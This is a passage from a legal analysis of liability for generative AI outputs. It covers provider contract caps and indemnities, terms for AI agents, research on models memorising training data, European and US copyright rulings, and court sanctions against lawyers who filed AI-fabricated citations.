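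These clauses can leave a customer liable for much more than the cap. Under OpenAI's May 2025 business agreement, the cap does not apply to either side's indemnity, and the customer must cover third-party claims related to its content, which includes the model's outputs. If the visitors whose data leaked sued both the provider and the consultancy, the provider could try to recover its damages and legal fees from the consultancy without any limit, while the consultancy could recover at most $12,000 from the provider.

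A business that uses a consumer account may be even worse off. OpenAI requires it to cover claims arising from its use of the service, a requirement that does not apply to individuals under the consumer terms. The business also does not get the promise OpenAI makes to business customers that the service will match its documentation.

Of the 72 tools whose terms require users to make promises about copyright, half require them to promise that their use will not infringe anyone's rights. Users cannot reliably keep that promise, because the same request can produce different outputs and they do not know what the model has memorised. In an example from Newman and Sawicki, a jury orders a provider to pay $300,000 for ten infringing outputs, and the provider could then demand the whole sum from the user who requested them.

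Suing paying customers would be bad for business, so providers may rarely enforce these clauses. Newman and Sawicki accept this but point out that the music industry sued individual file sharers in the 2000s. They also note that an insolvent provider's affairs would pass to a trustee, who must collect money for creditors and has no customers to keep. A deployer should therefore treat the indemnity as a real liability, though probably a remote one while its provider is solvent.

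### Terms for AI agents

An AI agent can send a message, change a file or buy something before anyone has reviewed its decision. OpenAI added terms for agents around the end of September 2026, according to ConductAtlas. Under these terms, customers are responsible for any transactions their agents make, and for "actions they take and content they share on your behalf". Customers must also set limits on their agents and review what they do, with oversight that suits the task and its possible consequences.

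Under OpenAI's wording, a customer could argue that an action it never authorised was not taken "on your behalf". Other companies have tried to rule out that argument. According to *Vendors are Deflecting Liability for Anything 'AI'*, a blog post by PromptArmor, which sells alerts about changes to vendors' terms, the software company Docker disclaims liability for agents' actions "regardless of whether such actions were authorized, anticipated, or foreseeable". Docker also requires customers to indemnify it against claims from those actions. Splunk, another software company, appears to accept liability for defects in its own AI features and for gross negligence, but makes customers responsible for reviewing and approving what its agents do.

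The businesses an agent deals with can impose similar terms on the customer. The bank JPMorgan Chase holds customers responsible for an agent even if it "exceeds the authority you gave it", according to terms quoted by PromptArmor. The shopping service Instacart, in terms quoted by ConductAtlas, warns that such tools may "act inconsistently with your intent" and disclaims responsibility. If an agent misreads an instruction and pays the wrong supplier, the customer may have no contractual claim against the agent's provider or the bank.

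Reviewing each action beforehand would catch many of these mistakes, but it would also remove much of the reason for using an agent. A more practical precaution is to limit what the agent can do, for instance by giving it an account with a small balance. The customer can do this without knowing how or why the agent might fail.

### Negotiated contracts

A customer with enough bargaining power can get better terms, usually at a higher price. The Goodwin partners report that enterprise options can include higher caps on the provider's liability and a limit on the customer's own. Raising the consultancy's cap to three times its annual fees would let it recover at most $36,000, still less than a fifth of its loss from the breach.

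Some contracts include an AI addendum, which sets out additional terms for AI. A deployer may ask the provider to promise that a system is fit for its purpose and materially free of defects, to report problems that affect its reliability, and to keep logs of its operation. Some providers also agree to supply a model card, which describes how the model performed in tests. For errors that a deployer cannot detect, these promises of information may help more than a higher cap on the provider's liability. The information can help the deployer avoid the loss, and can serve as evidence if it later has to prove what the provider knew.

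A promise about accuracy is harder to write. If a provider promised that at least 95% of answers would be correct, one wrong answer would not break the promise. The customer would have to show that more than 5% of answers were wrong, using a test both sides had accepted in advance. Even then, the customer might receive only a credit against future fees, one of the remedies Mack proposes for such warranties in *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*.

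Mack compares contracts from AI vendors with ordinary contracts for online software, using data from TermScout, a company that certifies contracts.

| Term | AI vendors | Online software generally |
|---|---|---|
| Caps the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Promises that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Promises to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |

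Liability caps are almost as common in ordinary software contracts as in AI contracts. The two differ more in what vendors promise about the product, and OpenAI's business agreement is better than most in this respect. Mack does not say how many AI contracts the percentages cover or how TermScout chose them, and the data date from early 2025. The percentages support a general comparison but not an estimate of what a particular buyer could negotiate.

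### Why providers use these terms

Providers have good reasons to limit their liability, and the simplest is price. If one customer in a hundred lost $200,000 each year and the provider had to cover the loss, the average cost would be $2,000 per customer. To recover that, the provider would have to raise the price of a $12,000 subscription by about a sixth, even for customers who only draft routine emails. A low cap with an option to buy a higher one lets customers with more at stake pay for extra protection.

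Providers also cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose model, so, like the manufacturers in Hay and Spier's example, they may have to charge careful and reckless customers the same price. Losses are hard to limit because a recurring fault in a model can affect many customers at once. If 1,000 firms each suffered the consultancy's $200,000 loss, together they would have paid $12 million in annual fees and could claim $200 million. According to Mack, vendors also argue that rigid warranties are hard to apply to a technology that produces answers probabilistically.

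These arguments justify capping liability better than refusing to promise any accuracy. A provider can measure how often its model fails on a fixed set of tasks, and promising that rate would not expose it to unlimited losses. The arguments are weaker still for indemnities that make users pay for claims over text the model memorised, because the provider chose the training data.

The argument from price also holds only if customers know what protection they are giving up. Newman and Sawicki cite research in which only 0.2% of internet users clicked through to a site's terms. A large company's lawyers will read the terms, but a small consultancy may not discover its $12,000 cap until it makes a claim.

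### When courts refuse to enforce the terms

In the United States, courts usually enforce contract terms between businesses that limit liability for consequential loss. A customer can argue that a term is unconscionable, which generally means that both the way it was imposed and its content were very unfair. Newman and Sawicki call this a high hurdle, though consumers have a better chance than companies do. They consider the law less settled on whether online terms for ordinary users can exclude whole categories of damages. Some state courts might also refuse to enforce the broad indemnities.

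Customers can also argue that a limited remedy has "failed of its essential purpose", a rule in the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every US state has adopted for sales of goods. If a seller promises only to repair a machine and then cannot repair it, the buyer may be able to claim ordinary damages. The rule helps AI customers less because courts disagree about whether online software counts as goods, and a capped remedy that pays $12,000 has not failed merely because the customer lost more. OpenAI also states that its exclusion of consequential loss applies "even if a remedy fails of its essential purpose".

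English law gives business customers more protection. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a company that relies on its own standard terms to limit its liability must usually show that the limit was reasonable when the parties made the contract. Courts consider the parties' bargaining power and, for a cap, the supplier's resources and whether it could have insured against the loss.

In *St Albans City and District Council v International Computers Ltd* (1996), one of the leading cases, a program overstated the number of people liable for a local tax. The council failed to notice the error and set the tax too low. The supplier had limited its liability to £100,000, although its insurance covered £50 million, and the courts held the cap unreasonable. A small firm whose provider capped its liability at $12,000 could make a similar argument. The provider could reply that it sold a cheap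 general-purpose tool, not a costly program written for one task, and that it had told the customer to check every output.

The Act may not help a British firm if a foreign law governs its contract, unless the parties chose that law mainly to avoid the Act. Newman and Sawicki found that the terms for 91.9% of the tools they studied specify a governing law, most often California's.

Under the European Union's Unfair Contract Terms Directive, a term that a consumer did not negotiate is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. Pandit and colleagues argue that several AI terms may fail this test, including those that exclude consumers' rights when a service performs badly and those that let a provider change the service without a valid reason. They regard DeepSeek's insistence on Chinese law as a clear breach. The directive lists suspect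 terms but leaves the final decision to the courts.

The directive does not help the consultancy, because it is a business. National law may help in some countries. German courts, for example, also review standard terms between companies. An injured individual has separate protection, because a producer cannot use a contract to escape EU product liability.

Even a term that no court would enforce can discourage claims, because customers who read it may believe they have no rights. Newman and Sawicki compare this with California, which since 1872 has banned most clauses that stop employees from joining competitors. Employers there kept using the clauses, and workers kept obeying them. Newman and Sawicki therefore propose that lawmakers consider penalties for companies that keep using one-sided terms after the law has made them void.

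## Infringing outputs and the indemnities offered for them

Several large providers make no promises about accuracy but agree to protect their business customers if an output infringes someone's copyright. This protection covers an error that deployers often cannot detect, such as the memorised text in the consultancy's advertisement. Whether the consultancy recovers the $30,000 award from the provider depends on the conditions attached to the protection.

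### Infringing without knowing it

Copyright gives the owner of a text, image or tune the exclusive right to copy it and communicate it to the public. Anyone who does either without permission generally infringes, even unknowingly, unless an exception applies. The consultancy made its own copy when it published the advertisement. Copyright allows independent creation, so a human writer who had never seen the original could say that the resemblance was a coincidence. That defence is much weaker when the text came from a model trained on the original.

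The infringer's knowledge matters more to the size of the award. In the United States, an owner who registered the work in time can choose statutory damages, normally $750 to $30,000 per work. The consultancy's award is therefore the most a court would ordinarily give for one text. A court can award up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, or as little as $200 if the infringer had no reason to believe it was infringing. The $200 minimum is generally unavailable if the infringer had access to published copies carrying a copyright notice. It is not obvious that a deployer had "access" to a text that only its provider's training system had processed.

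German law lets a copyright owner stop an infringement without proving fault, but allows damages only if the infringer was at least negligent. English law excuses an infringer from damages only if it did not know, and had no reason to believe, that the work was under copyright.

### How often models copy in ordinary use

Deployers need to know how often a model reproduces existing text when nobody is trying to make it do so, but much research on memorisation measures what a determined person can extract. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) gave 3,696 everyday prompts, such as requests for a travel blog post or a tutorial, to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They compared the answers with ten terabytes of public web text and counted any run of at least 50 characters, or roughly eight words,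 that appeared there word for word.

Between 7% and 15% of the average model's output consisted of such runs. Many were stock phrases that nobody owns, so the percentage alone is a poor measure of infringement. Longer matches are more worrying for a deployer. About 2.5% of the texts contained a match of at least 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of at least 1,000, about the length of a long paragraph.

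At those rates, a consultancy that produced 500 texts a year would have about a 5% chance of receiving at least one with a 1,000-character match. A provider with 1,000 such customers should expect about 50 of these texts a year, even though most of the customers would receive none in a given year.

Explanatory texts overlapped with the web three to ten times as much as creative ones, and encyclopaedia-style entries averaged more than 27% overlap. When Aerni and colleagues asked for news articles about real events, overlap was almost twice as high for events before the models' training ended as for later ones. This suggests that the models were recalling text and not merely writing in the usual style of a news report. People writing on comparable tasks copied less, with a median overlap of zero, although a few film reviewers had plainly plagiarised. Asking for originality reduced the average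 overlap but did not prevent occasional very long copies.

The providers have since replaced these 2024 models. The web text ended in March 2022 and left out private sources, so the study probably missed some copying. But a match with a web page does not show that anyone would sue, because the page may be a copy of something free to use.

More recent work on deliberate extraction shows that models can retain large parts of copyrighted works. According to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), researchers have extracted some copyrighted works verbatim, and models can sometimes produce near-verbatim copies of works they do not reproduce exactly. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered about 77% of the first Harry Potter novel from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro without needing to bypass its safeguards, but only 4% from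 OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which eventually refused to continue. A deployer therefore cannot infer much about one model's behavior from another's.

Developers can reduce memorisation during training, a step unavailable to deployers who rent the model. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on an open Swiss model, describes a training method that leaves out selected words from what the model learns in a passage, so that it never learns the passage as an unbroken whole. When the researchers gave the finished model the first part of a passage from a book, its continuation resembled the original no more than chance would predict, however often the passage had appeared in training.

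A web search or a plagiarism checker would find many of the exact matches that Aerni and colleagues counted, but close paraphrases are harder to find.

### Whom the courts hold responsible

#### Germany

Two judgments from Munich place responsibility for the output on the provider. In the first, GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over nine song lyrics. ChatGPT had produced them in response to simple requests, such as for the words of a named song. Munich Regional Court I (2025) held that the model itself contained copies of the lyrics and that OpenAI was liable for those copies. OpenAI had described such copying as a "rare bug" that it was working to fix. The court reasoned that the risk of memorisation comes solely from the companies that operate the models, and that excusing them would leave copyright owners to bear it alone. It also held the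 operator responsible for the outputs, unless a user deliberately provokes them.

The reasoning is contested. Förster (2026), a German law professor, reports objections that a model's parameters do not represent any particular work and that an output has no fixed form until the model generates it. The case is now before the Munich Higher Regional Court, according to *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a case summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

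The second judgment, of 31 July 2026, concerned six songs and the music generator Suno. GEMA had entered the original lyrics, the title and a musical style, sometimes more than 100 times. Suno argued that GEMA had steered the system to the result. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026) reports that the court still held Suno, not its users, responsible because the trained model determined the music. That judgment is not final either.

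In the Suno case, Munich Regional Court I (2026) also noted that copying even a small part of a song can infringe if that part is creative in its own right. The court asked whether an average listener would recognise original elements of the song. The judges compared the recordings by ear, with help from the sheet music, and refused to appoint an expert. They recognised "Daddy Cool" in one output even though its chords were different and its bass line was simpler. An employee choosing music for an advertisement would hear the resemblance only if they already knew the original.

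Neither judgment protects a business that publishes the output. GEMA sued the companies that generated the copies. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that it also wants licence fees when users make outputs available to the public. A copyright owner could therefore pursue the provider for generating a text and the deployer for using it in an advertisement.

#### The EU Court of Justice

The first generative AI case at the EU Court of Justice, *Like Company v Google*, concerns Google's Gemini chatbot, which can retrieve news articles from the web while it prepares an answer. A Hungarian publisher says that the answers reproduced its articles. Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the court before it rules, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. According to the court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he considers that a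 chatbot can repeat the facts in an article, but that it may infringe if the article's wording remains so recognisable that the reader no longer needs the original.

Szpunar would hold the provider responsible if such use is inherent in its business model, or if the provider has not taken credible and effective measures to prevent that use. The second condition resembles negligence, since it depends on the provider's precautions. Under the Munich approach, OpenAI's efforts to fix the bug did not excuse the company.

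Some of the views on training in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) are expressly provisional. The court does not have to follow the opinion, and Digital Policy Alert's policy tracker, *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*, lists the case as still under deliberation. At the hearing in March, Google's lawyer accepted that such systems cannot completely rule out memorisation but said there was no evidence of it in this case, Hong reported for Courthouse News.

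Text copied from a retrieved article is often easier to catch than memorised text, which comes with no link to its source. A chatbot that retrieves an article can link to it, and the user can compare the output with the article.

#### The United Kingdom

The leading English case provides little guidance on copied works. Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its copyright claim over outputs after Stability changed the product to block the relevant prompts, as Simkins' *Secondary ruling in Getty's UK showdown with Stability AI* explains. Only a provider could take a precaution like this, because it required changing the product.

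In November 2025 the High Court rejected Getty's remaining copyright claim. According to Hogan Lovells' *United Kingdom*, the court held that the model was not an "infringing copy" because it did not store the photographs. Getty obtained permission to appeal on this point. The Munich court took the opposite view of language models that could reproduce lyrics.

Getty won a small part of its trade mark claim. Some early versions of Stable Diffusion had produced images with Getty's watermarks, and the court held Stability liable for them. Mondaq's *Getty Images v Stability AI focus on trade mark infringement* stresses that the finding was limited, because a claimant needs evidence tied to particular model versions and to realistic user behaviour. The judge refused Stability permission to appeal, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*.

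#### The United States

American law may put more of the responsibility on the user. Direct infringement requires a deliberate act that causes the copy. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), a case about remote video recorders, a federal appeals court held that the customer who pressed "record" made the copy. An AI provider can similarly argue that the customer who enters a prompt makes the copy, so copyright owners also sue AI companies for contributing to their users' infringement.

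In April 2025 a federal judge in New York let newspapers pursue a contributory infringement claim against OpenAI. That claim can succeed only if someone else, in this case a user, would be the direct infringer. In October 2025 the same judge refused to dismiss authors' claims that ChatGPT's outputs themselves infringed, citing a detailed summary of *A Game of Thrones* as an example. Both rulings decided only that the claims could continue.

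Two better-known decisions from 2025, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, favoured the AI companies on training. Reed Smith notes that the claimants in those cases had not shown outputs that closely resembled their books. A deployer whose advertisement closely resembles a book can therefore take little reassurance from these decisions.

### What the indemnities promise

Adobe, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic introduced indemnities for AI outputs between June 2023 and January 2024. The table compares their standard terms as of 2025. Providers revise these terms often, and a customer has to rely on the version in its own contract.

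| Provider | Who qualifies | Required safeguards | Edited output | Trade marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Commercial customers of listed paid products | Leave filters on; some Azure customers must add safeguards and test them | Cover ends if the customer should know the change is likely to infringe | No cover for use in trade |
| OpenAI | API and enterprise customers | Use the citation, filtering and safety features supplied | No cover | No cover for use in trade |
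| Google | Business customers of listed services | Do not ignore or disable citations, filters or instructions | No cover | No cover for use in trade |
| Anthropic | Paying customers on commercial terms | No separate list, but breach of the terms can end cover | No cover to the extent that the change caused the claim | No cover for use in trade |
| Adobe | Customers whose plan includes cover for listed Firefly features | Use only the features that qualify | No cover to the extent that the change caused the claim | Included, subject to how the customer uses the image |

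The first condition is the type of account. If two employees get the same infringing text from the same model, only the one with a qualifying business account has an indemnity. Adobe's indemnity also depends on the feature used. Its Firefly image generator offers other companies' models alongside Adobe's own, but Adobe does not indemnify outputs from the other companies' models.

An indemnity also protects only the provider's own customer. If the consultancy had bought its writing tool from a small software firm that used OpenAI's model, the software firm would hold the indemnity. The consultancy would need a separate indemnity from the software firm, which may have much less money than OpenAI.

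A provider that accepts a claim normally takes control of the defence. The customer must report the claim promptly and cooperate, and usually cannot settle without the provider's consent. This saves the customer legal fees, but the two parties' interests can conflict. The consultancy might want to apologise, pay and withdraw the advertisement within a week, while the provider might want to fight for years to avoid a bad precedent about its training data.

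The ordinary liability cap usually does not apply to these indemnities. OpenAI's May 2025 business agreement exempts its indemnity from the cap, and Microsoft, Google and Anthropic do the same in their standard commercial terms. For Adobe, any cap would be in the customer's own contract. The exemption is a large concession, given that the consultancy can recover at most $12,000 for its other losses.

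### Which exclusions depend on spotting the copy

Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all withdraw cover if the customer knew, or should have known, that the output was likely to infringe. This exclusion depends on whether the deployer could have detected the problem. It clearly applies to someone who asks for a pastiche of a named novel and publishes the result after recognising whole sentences, but it should not apply to a firm that receives an obscure passage in answer to an ordinary request.

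Many cases will fall between these. Suppose a web search for one sentence would have found the original, but nobody at the consultancy searched. The provider could cite the clause that makes customers responsible for evaluating outputs, and argue that the consultancy should have known. The consultancy could reply that the clause concerns accuracy, and that firms do not normally search for every sentence they publish. A short record of what it asked for and how it checked the result would help its case. The exclusion then works rather like the rule that De Chiara and colleagues analyse, under which the provider pays only if the deployer checked.

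The rules about filters are easier to follow, because a deployer knows whether it switched one off. Microsoft asks more of businesses that build their own products on its Azure OpenAI service. They must instruct the model to avoid infringement, use tools that detect protected text and code, test for copied material and keep the results. A large company can do this, but a small one may not discover that it missed a step until it claims the indemnity. The rule against "ignoring" citations is also less clear than the rule against disabling filters. If an answer links to six articles and an employee opens two, the provider could argue that the employee ignored the other four.

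Customers must also have the right to use whatever they put into the model. They usually know where a document came from, but not always who owns it. In the case GEMA won in Munich, the court held Suno responsible for the music even though GEMA had typed in the original lyrics. A deployer that enters somebody else's lyrics would probably lose an indemnity with this condition, even if a court held the provider responsible.

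The trade mark exclusion is less harsh than it looks, because a deployer can find a trade mark much more easily than a memorised paragraph. Companies register most of their important marks in public databases, and anyone can see a watermark like Getty's in an image. The deployer also decides whether to use a name as a brand or just mention it in an article. A search will still miss some infringements, such as a logo that resembles an unregistered mark.

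Where an indemnity excludes edited output, an employee can lose the deployer's cover by changing the text, with no reason to think that the change matters. Anthropic's exclusion applies only to the extent that the claim arises from the modification, so correcting a comma in a paragraph the model memorised should not end the cover. OpenAI's exclusion has no such limit and also applies to outputs used in combination with other companies' products, so read literally it could exclude almost any finished advertisement.

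Anthropic separately excludes claims that a customer has used a patented invention contained in an output, so the customer bears that risk. Code can implement a patented method without resembling anyone else's code, and a proper patent search is slow and expensive, so this kind of infringement is nearly impossible for a small firm to detect.

### The consultancy's $30,000 under two contracts

Suppose the consultancy used OpenAI's API on the 2025 business terms, asked for an ordinary advertisement, left the filters on and published the text unchanged. The text copied an obscure work, and the work's owner sues. The consultancy notifies OpenAI at once. The defense costs $50,000, and the court awards the owner $30,000. The indemnity should cover the full $80,000, which is nearly seven times the annual fee. The consultancy would still have to withdraw the advertisement, and OpenAI does not promise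 to pay for a replacement or for lost customers.

Now suppose an employee shortened two sentences and placed the text beside a photograph from another supplier. OpenAI could refuse the claim because the consultancy had modified the output and combined it with other material. The consultancy would argue that the infringing passage came straight from the model, and a court might read the exclusion narrowly. But if OpenAI won, the consultancy would probably recover nothing, because the service is sold "as is". Keeping the original output would at least let the consultancy show which words the model wrote.

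The result is worse if the employee used a personal subscription costing $20 a month. OpenAI's January 2026 consumer terms contain no indemnity for the user. Their cap of twelve months' payments would limit any recovery to $240, and the firm might also have to indemnify OpenAI.

For a firm that publishes a lot of AI-written text, the choice of account may matter more than any check it could make on the text. The firm can choose its account before anything goes wrong and without knowing what the model has memorised.

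### Why the promise stops at intellectual property

These indemnities cover intellectual property claims, so they would not cover the consultancy's other losses. Citing a nonexistent study does not infringe copyright, and the visitors whose data leaked have no intellectual property claim over the faulty web form. The indemnities also would not cover a claim by someone whom an output falsely accuses of fraud.

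One explanation is that software companies have long promised to defend customers against claims that a product infringes somebody's rights, while far fewer promise to cover losses when it malfunctions. Corporate buyers expected the same protection for AI, particularly once authors and artists began suing its developers, and extending a familiar clause to outputs was easier than writing a new one.

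Providers also have their own reasons to fight these claims. A lawsuit over a customer's advertisement can lead to questions about how the provider obtained its training data and whether the model contains a copy of the work. The provider would rather have its own lawyers answer those questions than a small consultancy that might concede them. In Germany, the provider may itself be liable for the output. A client's complaint about a false citation seldom threatens the provider in this way.

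Copyright claims are also likely to cost less to cover. If one business customer in 1,000 faced an $80,000 claim each year, coverage would cost $80 per customer, less than 1% of a $12,000 subscription. The earlier example of $200,000 losses came to $2,000 per customer. Nobody has published the true rates, but false statements are certainly more common than lawsuits over copied paragraphs, and the harm they do depends more on how the customer uses the model.

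Providers can also control copying with methods that are relatively easy to test. They can remove duplicates from training data, change the training method or compare an output with a list of protected works before showing it. No similar list exists for false statements. Paying for every false statement would also give customers less reason to check outputs.

That last argument does not work for errors the customer could not reasonably have found. A security flaw that no available tool recognises is as hidden from the consultancy as the memorised text, and the provider may be the only company that could have trained the model to avoid it. A provider could offer limited cover for such flaws, on conditions like those it already uses for copyright. For example, it could require that the customer ran a named scanning tool and did not ignore its warnings. Unlike the copyright indemnities, this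 cover would probably need a cap.

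## Fabricated citations, false statements and the duty to check

Providers' copyright indemnities do not cover false statements, so they cannot help the consultancy get back the $40,000 it refunded for a report that cited a nonexistent study. Its chances of recovering the money depend on its contracts and on negligence law, where the main issue is how carefully AI users must check the output. Most court decisions on this issue involve lawyers, probably because judges and opponents look up the cases that lawyers cite.

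### Which citation errors are hardest to find

| Error | How to find it | Why people miss it |
|---|---|---|
| The source does not exist | Search for its title or case number | The title and author look plausible, so nobody searches |
| The source exists, but the quotation is wrong | Open the source and search for the quoted words | The checker stops after confirming that the source exists |
| The source exists but does not support the claim | Read the relevant part and understand it | The source is on the right subject, and judging it may take expertise |

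Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes an error that moved down this table. A lawyer had cited real cases but attributed quotations to them that they did not contain. After learning of the problem, the lawyer deleted the quotation marks but did not correct what the filing said about the cases. Anyone could have found the original error by searching the cases for the quoted words, but finding the remaining error required reading them. The lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. The court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 and did not penalise the firm.

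Rules about checking tend to focus on errors that are easier to catch. One American state's court rules now require filers to verify that the legal authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). This requirement plainly covers invented cases and probably covers false quotations, but it is less clear whether it covers a correctly cited case that did not decide what the filing claims.

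### How often models make these errors

The error rates of 17% to 33% given earlier for legal research tools are from 2024 and are now out of date. Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford put about 200 legal questions to products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and marked the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a real source that did not support its claim, so the rates cover much more than invented cases.

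*AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), an essay written with the data scientist Nathan Sanders, gives a newer figure for a general-purpose product. It cites tests from early 2026 in which about 10% of Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above search results, contained mistakes. These mistakes need not involve citations, so the figure does not show how often a model invents a source.

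Even a low error rate per citation can matter in a long document. Suppose a model invents one citation in 200 and the consultancy's report has 40. If the errors are independent, the chance that the report contains at least one invented source is 1 − 0.995⁴⁰, or about 18%. If the model invents only one in 1,000, the chance falls to about 4%, but a firm that writes 50 such reports a year should still expect about two to contain an invented source.

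Court records provide examples of AI errors but no error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases* analysed 342 of these cases and found that 91% involved nonexistent cases or citations. More than half of those also involved other errors, such as false quotations.

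The 91% probably reflects both how often models invent cases and how easy invented cases are to catch. An opponent will complain at once if they cannot find a cited case, but may never notice that a real case on the right subject does not support the argument.

### How courts treat professionals who did not check

The first widely publicised case was *Mata v. Avianca*, which a federal court in New York decided in June 2023. Two lawyers had relied on cases that ChatGPT had invented. One had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and accepted its answer that it was, which is not an independent check. The court imposed a $5,000 penalty. According to Vaquill, a legal data company, the court found bad faith because the lawyers had consciously avoided the truth and made misleading statements to it.

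England's High Court dealt with two cases together in June 2025. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, a barrister had cited five cases that did not exist. In *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, a claim for £89.4 million, 18 of the 45 cited cases did not exist, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve. The court referred lawyers from both cases to their regulators.

The client in *Al-Haroun* did the research with public AI tools, and the solicitors relied on it. A professional can therefore be responsible for an AI error without having used AI. The same would presumably apply to a consultancy that copied an invented study from a freelancer's draft.

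Charlotin's database grew from 116 cases in May 2025 (Willison, 2025, *AI Hallucination Cases*) to 2,184 by 10 October 2026. In Vaquill's analysis of the 1,492 American entries, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The number of entries involving lawyers rose from four in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. More lawyers now use the tools and more opponents look for errors, so the rise does not mean that the tools have got worse.

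Most financial penalties are small. Among the 158 American entries that involve a lawyer and a sum of money, the median is $3,000. The largest is $110,204, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, though such totals can include an opponent's legal fees. An Ontario tribunal ordered a lawyer to pay the profession's regulator C$31,150 in costs, reportedly a Canadian record, according to Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026).

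How a lawyer responds after an error is discovered often affects the penalty. In June 2026, the federal appeals court in *Lnu v. Blanche* fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The court wrote that it might have been more lenient if they had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they tried to correct the filing.

Courts have been less sympathetic to lawyers who trusted a reputable tool. In *United States v. Farris* (April 2026), the lawyer had used CoCounsel, a product from the legal publisher Westlaw. The court pointed out that even tools from trusted legal suppliers can make errors. A lack of time may reduce the penalty, but it doesn't remove the duty to check. In a Delaware case, a local lawyer received, at the last minute, a brief containing invented authorities. The judge found that this lawyer had broken professional rules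 but fined only two colleagues, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

Sanctions do not compensate the lawyer's own client, who may lose far more. A New York judge ended a case by ruling against the side whose lawyer had filed false citations, and ordered the lawyer to pay the opposing lawyers nearly $39,000, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. A client in that position may be able to sue the lawyer for negligence, but would have to show that the lost case was worth something.

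Outside the courts, the usual result is a refund. Deloitte's Australian firm agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee for the government report mentioned earlier. An academic had noticed that the report cited a book that a colleague had never written, on a subject outside the colleague's field. The government department said the corrections did not affect the report's recommendations, which may help explain why the refund was only partial.

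There is no well-known case in which a professional has made the provider of an AI tool pay for a sanction or a refund. The terms described earlier make such a claim unattractive, and many court records would not help support it. Charlotin's database does not name the tool in 466 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers.

### What English law expects of professionals

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's Legal Statement of July 2026 considers when people are liable for harm they did not intend AI to cause. Few AI liability cases have reached the courts, so judges have had little chance to test its conclusions.

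Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs that its employees commit at work, even if the employer was careful. The Taskforce considers that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, because AI is not a legal person and cannot commit a legal wrong. Whittaker explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that an employer can still be liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly. If an analyst at the consultancy pasted in the false citation without looking it up, the consultancy would be liable. But if the analyst had taken every reasonable precaution and an error still got through, the analyst would have committed no wrong, so the consultancy could not be vicariously liable.

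Some organisations owe duties that they cannot pass to anyone else, such as a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the final version of the Statement adds that such an organisation is likely to be liable for harm from AI even if it was not negligent in using the system. It could then claim a contribution from a developer that was at fault. A consultancy probably owes its clients no such duty, so it would be liable only if it was negligent or broke its contract.

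Professionals are held to the skill and care of a competent member of their profession. The Taskforce expects courts to rely on expert evidence and professional guidance, and describes the standard as "profession-specific, task-specific, and situation-specific" (quoted in Clyde & Co, *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms*, 2026). A professional can fall short by choosing an unsuitable model, not understanding its limits or not testing its output. The Statement gives the example of a barrister who leaves invented cases in a written argument, which breaches the duty of care and may also be contempt of court (Hughes-Williams and Brain, *Legal statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026).

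According to CMS's *UKJT consultation*, the Taskforce considered in the draft Statement that telling a client about the use of AI does not excuse selecting or supervising the tool poorly.

Avoiding AI can also carry legal risk. The Taskforce suggests that a radiologist could be negligent for not using an affordable system that is very good at finding tumours, and an auditor for not using AI to look for fraud among a very large number of similar transactions. These examples come from Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026). They weaken the argument that a deployer can always protect itself by refusing to rely on output it cannot verify. If competent colleagues would use the tool, a deployer may need a good reason to refuse.

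#### Claims against developers

The Taskforce thinks a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm from an AI system acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*. As noted earlier, however, it considers developers of general-purpose models less exposed to liability, especially for uses they could not foresee.

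Invented citations are foreseeable, so a claimant might try to use the first of these views against the company that made the model. But a business that has lost only money must show more than foreseeability. English law generally allows a negligence claim for pure economic loss, meaning lost money unconnected with injury or damage to property, only if the defendant assumed responsibility to the claimant. A provider that sells the same chatbot to millions of customers and tells them all to check its answers can usually deny that it assumed responsibility.

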